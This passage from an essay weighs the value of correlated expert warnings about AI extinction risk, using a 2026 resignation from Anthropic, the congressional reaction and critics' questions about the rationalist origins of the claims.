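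which is an even chance. But if the second expert believes it only because the first one does, the chance stays at 25 per cent, and it stays there if a hundred more of the first expert's friends sign a letter. Real cases fall somewhere in between. Members of a close-knit community do check each other's reasoning, but their agreement is worth less than the number of signatures suggests.

The same arithmetic limits how far suspicion of the first expert can lower the estimate. If it turns out that the expert would have sounded the alarm whether or not the danger was real, the warning was not evidence either way. The chance then goes back to 10 per cent, not to zero, because 10 per cent was the estimate before the warning.

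### The quarrel over origins in 2026

This matters much more now than when the lists had a few hundred readers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

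Within days this was national news in the United States. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency", and *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (Reuters, 2026) reported that a growing number of lawmakers were calling for new rules. Senators now consult Yudkowsky, who in 2000 had hoped that politicians would go as long as possible without hearing about the Singularity. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Sanders had invited senators of both parties to hear from Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

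Several critics asked where the alarm had come from. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had set off such a panic over claims that Bostrom and others had made for years. He was dismayed that journalists showed so little interest in the claims' "provenance". In his view, the AI industry has trained the public to believe in brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand, and a warning that those creations might kill us only strengthens that belief.

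Josh Marshall, founder of the news site Talking Points Memo, focused on the movement in *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, where he noted that Coxon had spent formative years among rationalists in London. Marshall thinks the popular versions of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism are largely absurd, and it gives him "a lot of pause" that so many of the people predicting doom belong to them. Three weeks later, in *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, he observed that such people are everywhere among those building AI as well as those warning about it. The funding that linked the Singularity Summit to DeepMind is one example of this overlap.

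Marshall wrote, correctly, that one cannot infer "AI is fine" from the absurdity of the movement. He also acknowledged that he lacked the background to judge the technical questions. A reader in that position can fairly ask where a claim came from, since he cannot check the reasoning and has to decide whom to trust. The better he can follow the argument or observe what AI systems do, the less it should matter who first made the argument and what else they believed. In 2001 there was nothing to observe, but AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so people can begin to measure how much each improvement helps with the next.

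*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) raises a different suspicion, that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast, not because they are afraid. This suspicion is about the companies' present interests and would apply equally if the Extropy Institute had never existed. It might explain why a company would welcome a pause that also bound its competitors. It explains Coxon less well, because he gave up his job and accused his employer of recklessness.

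Hinton does not fit either suspicion well. Ball concedes that nobody can call him a foot soldier. Hinton spent his career on neural networks, not on transhumanist mailing lists, and he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. On British television that September he called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable". He had surely met the community's arguments long before he accepted them, so he is not a wholly independent witness, but he is much more independent than a rationalist would be. Of the other two speakers Sanders invited to the briefing, Tegmark had founded an institute on existential risk with Jaan Tallinn and others, and Cotra had worked for years at a foundation run by effective altruists. A senator at the briefing was therefore not hearing from three independent experts, but would have been wrong to dismiss Hinton because of the Extropians, with whom he had no involvement.
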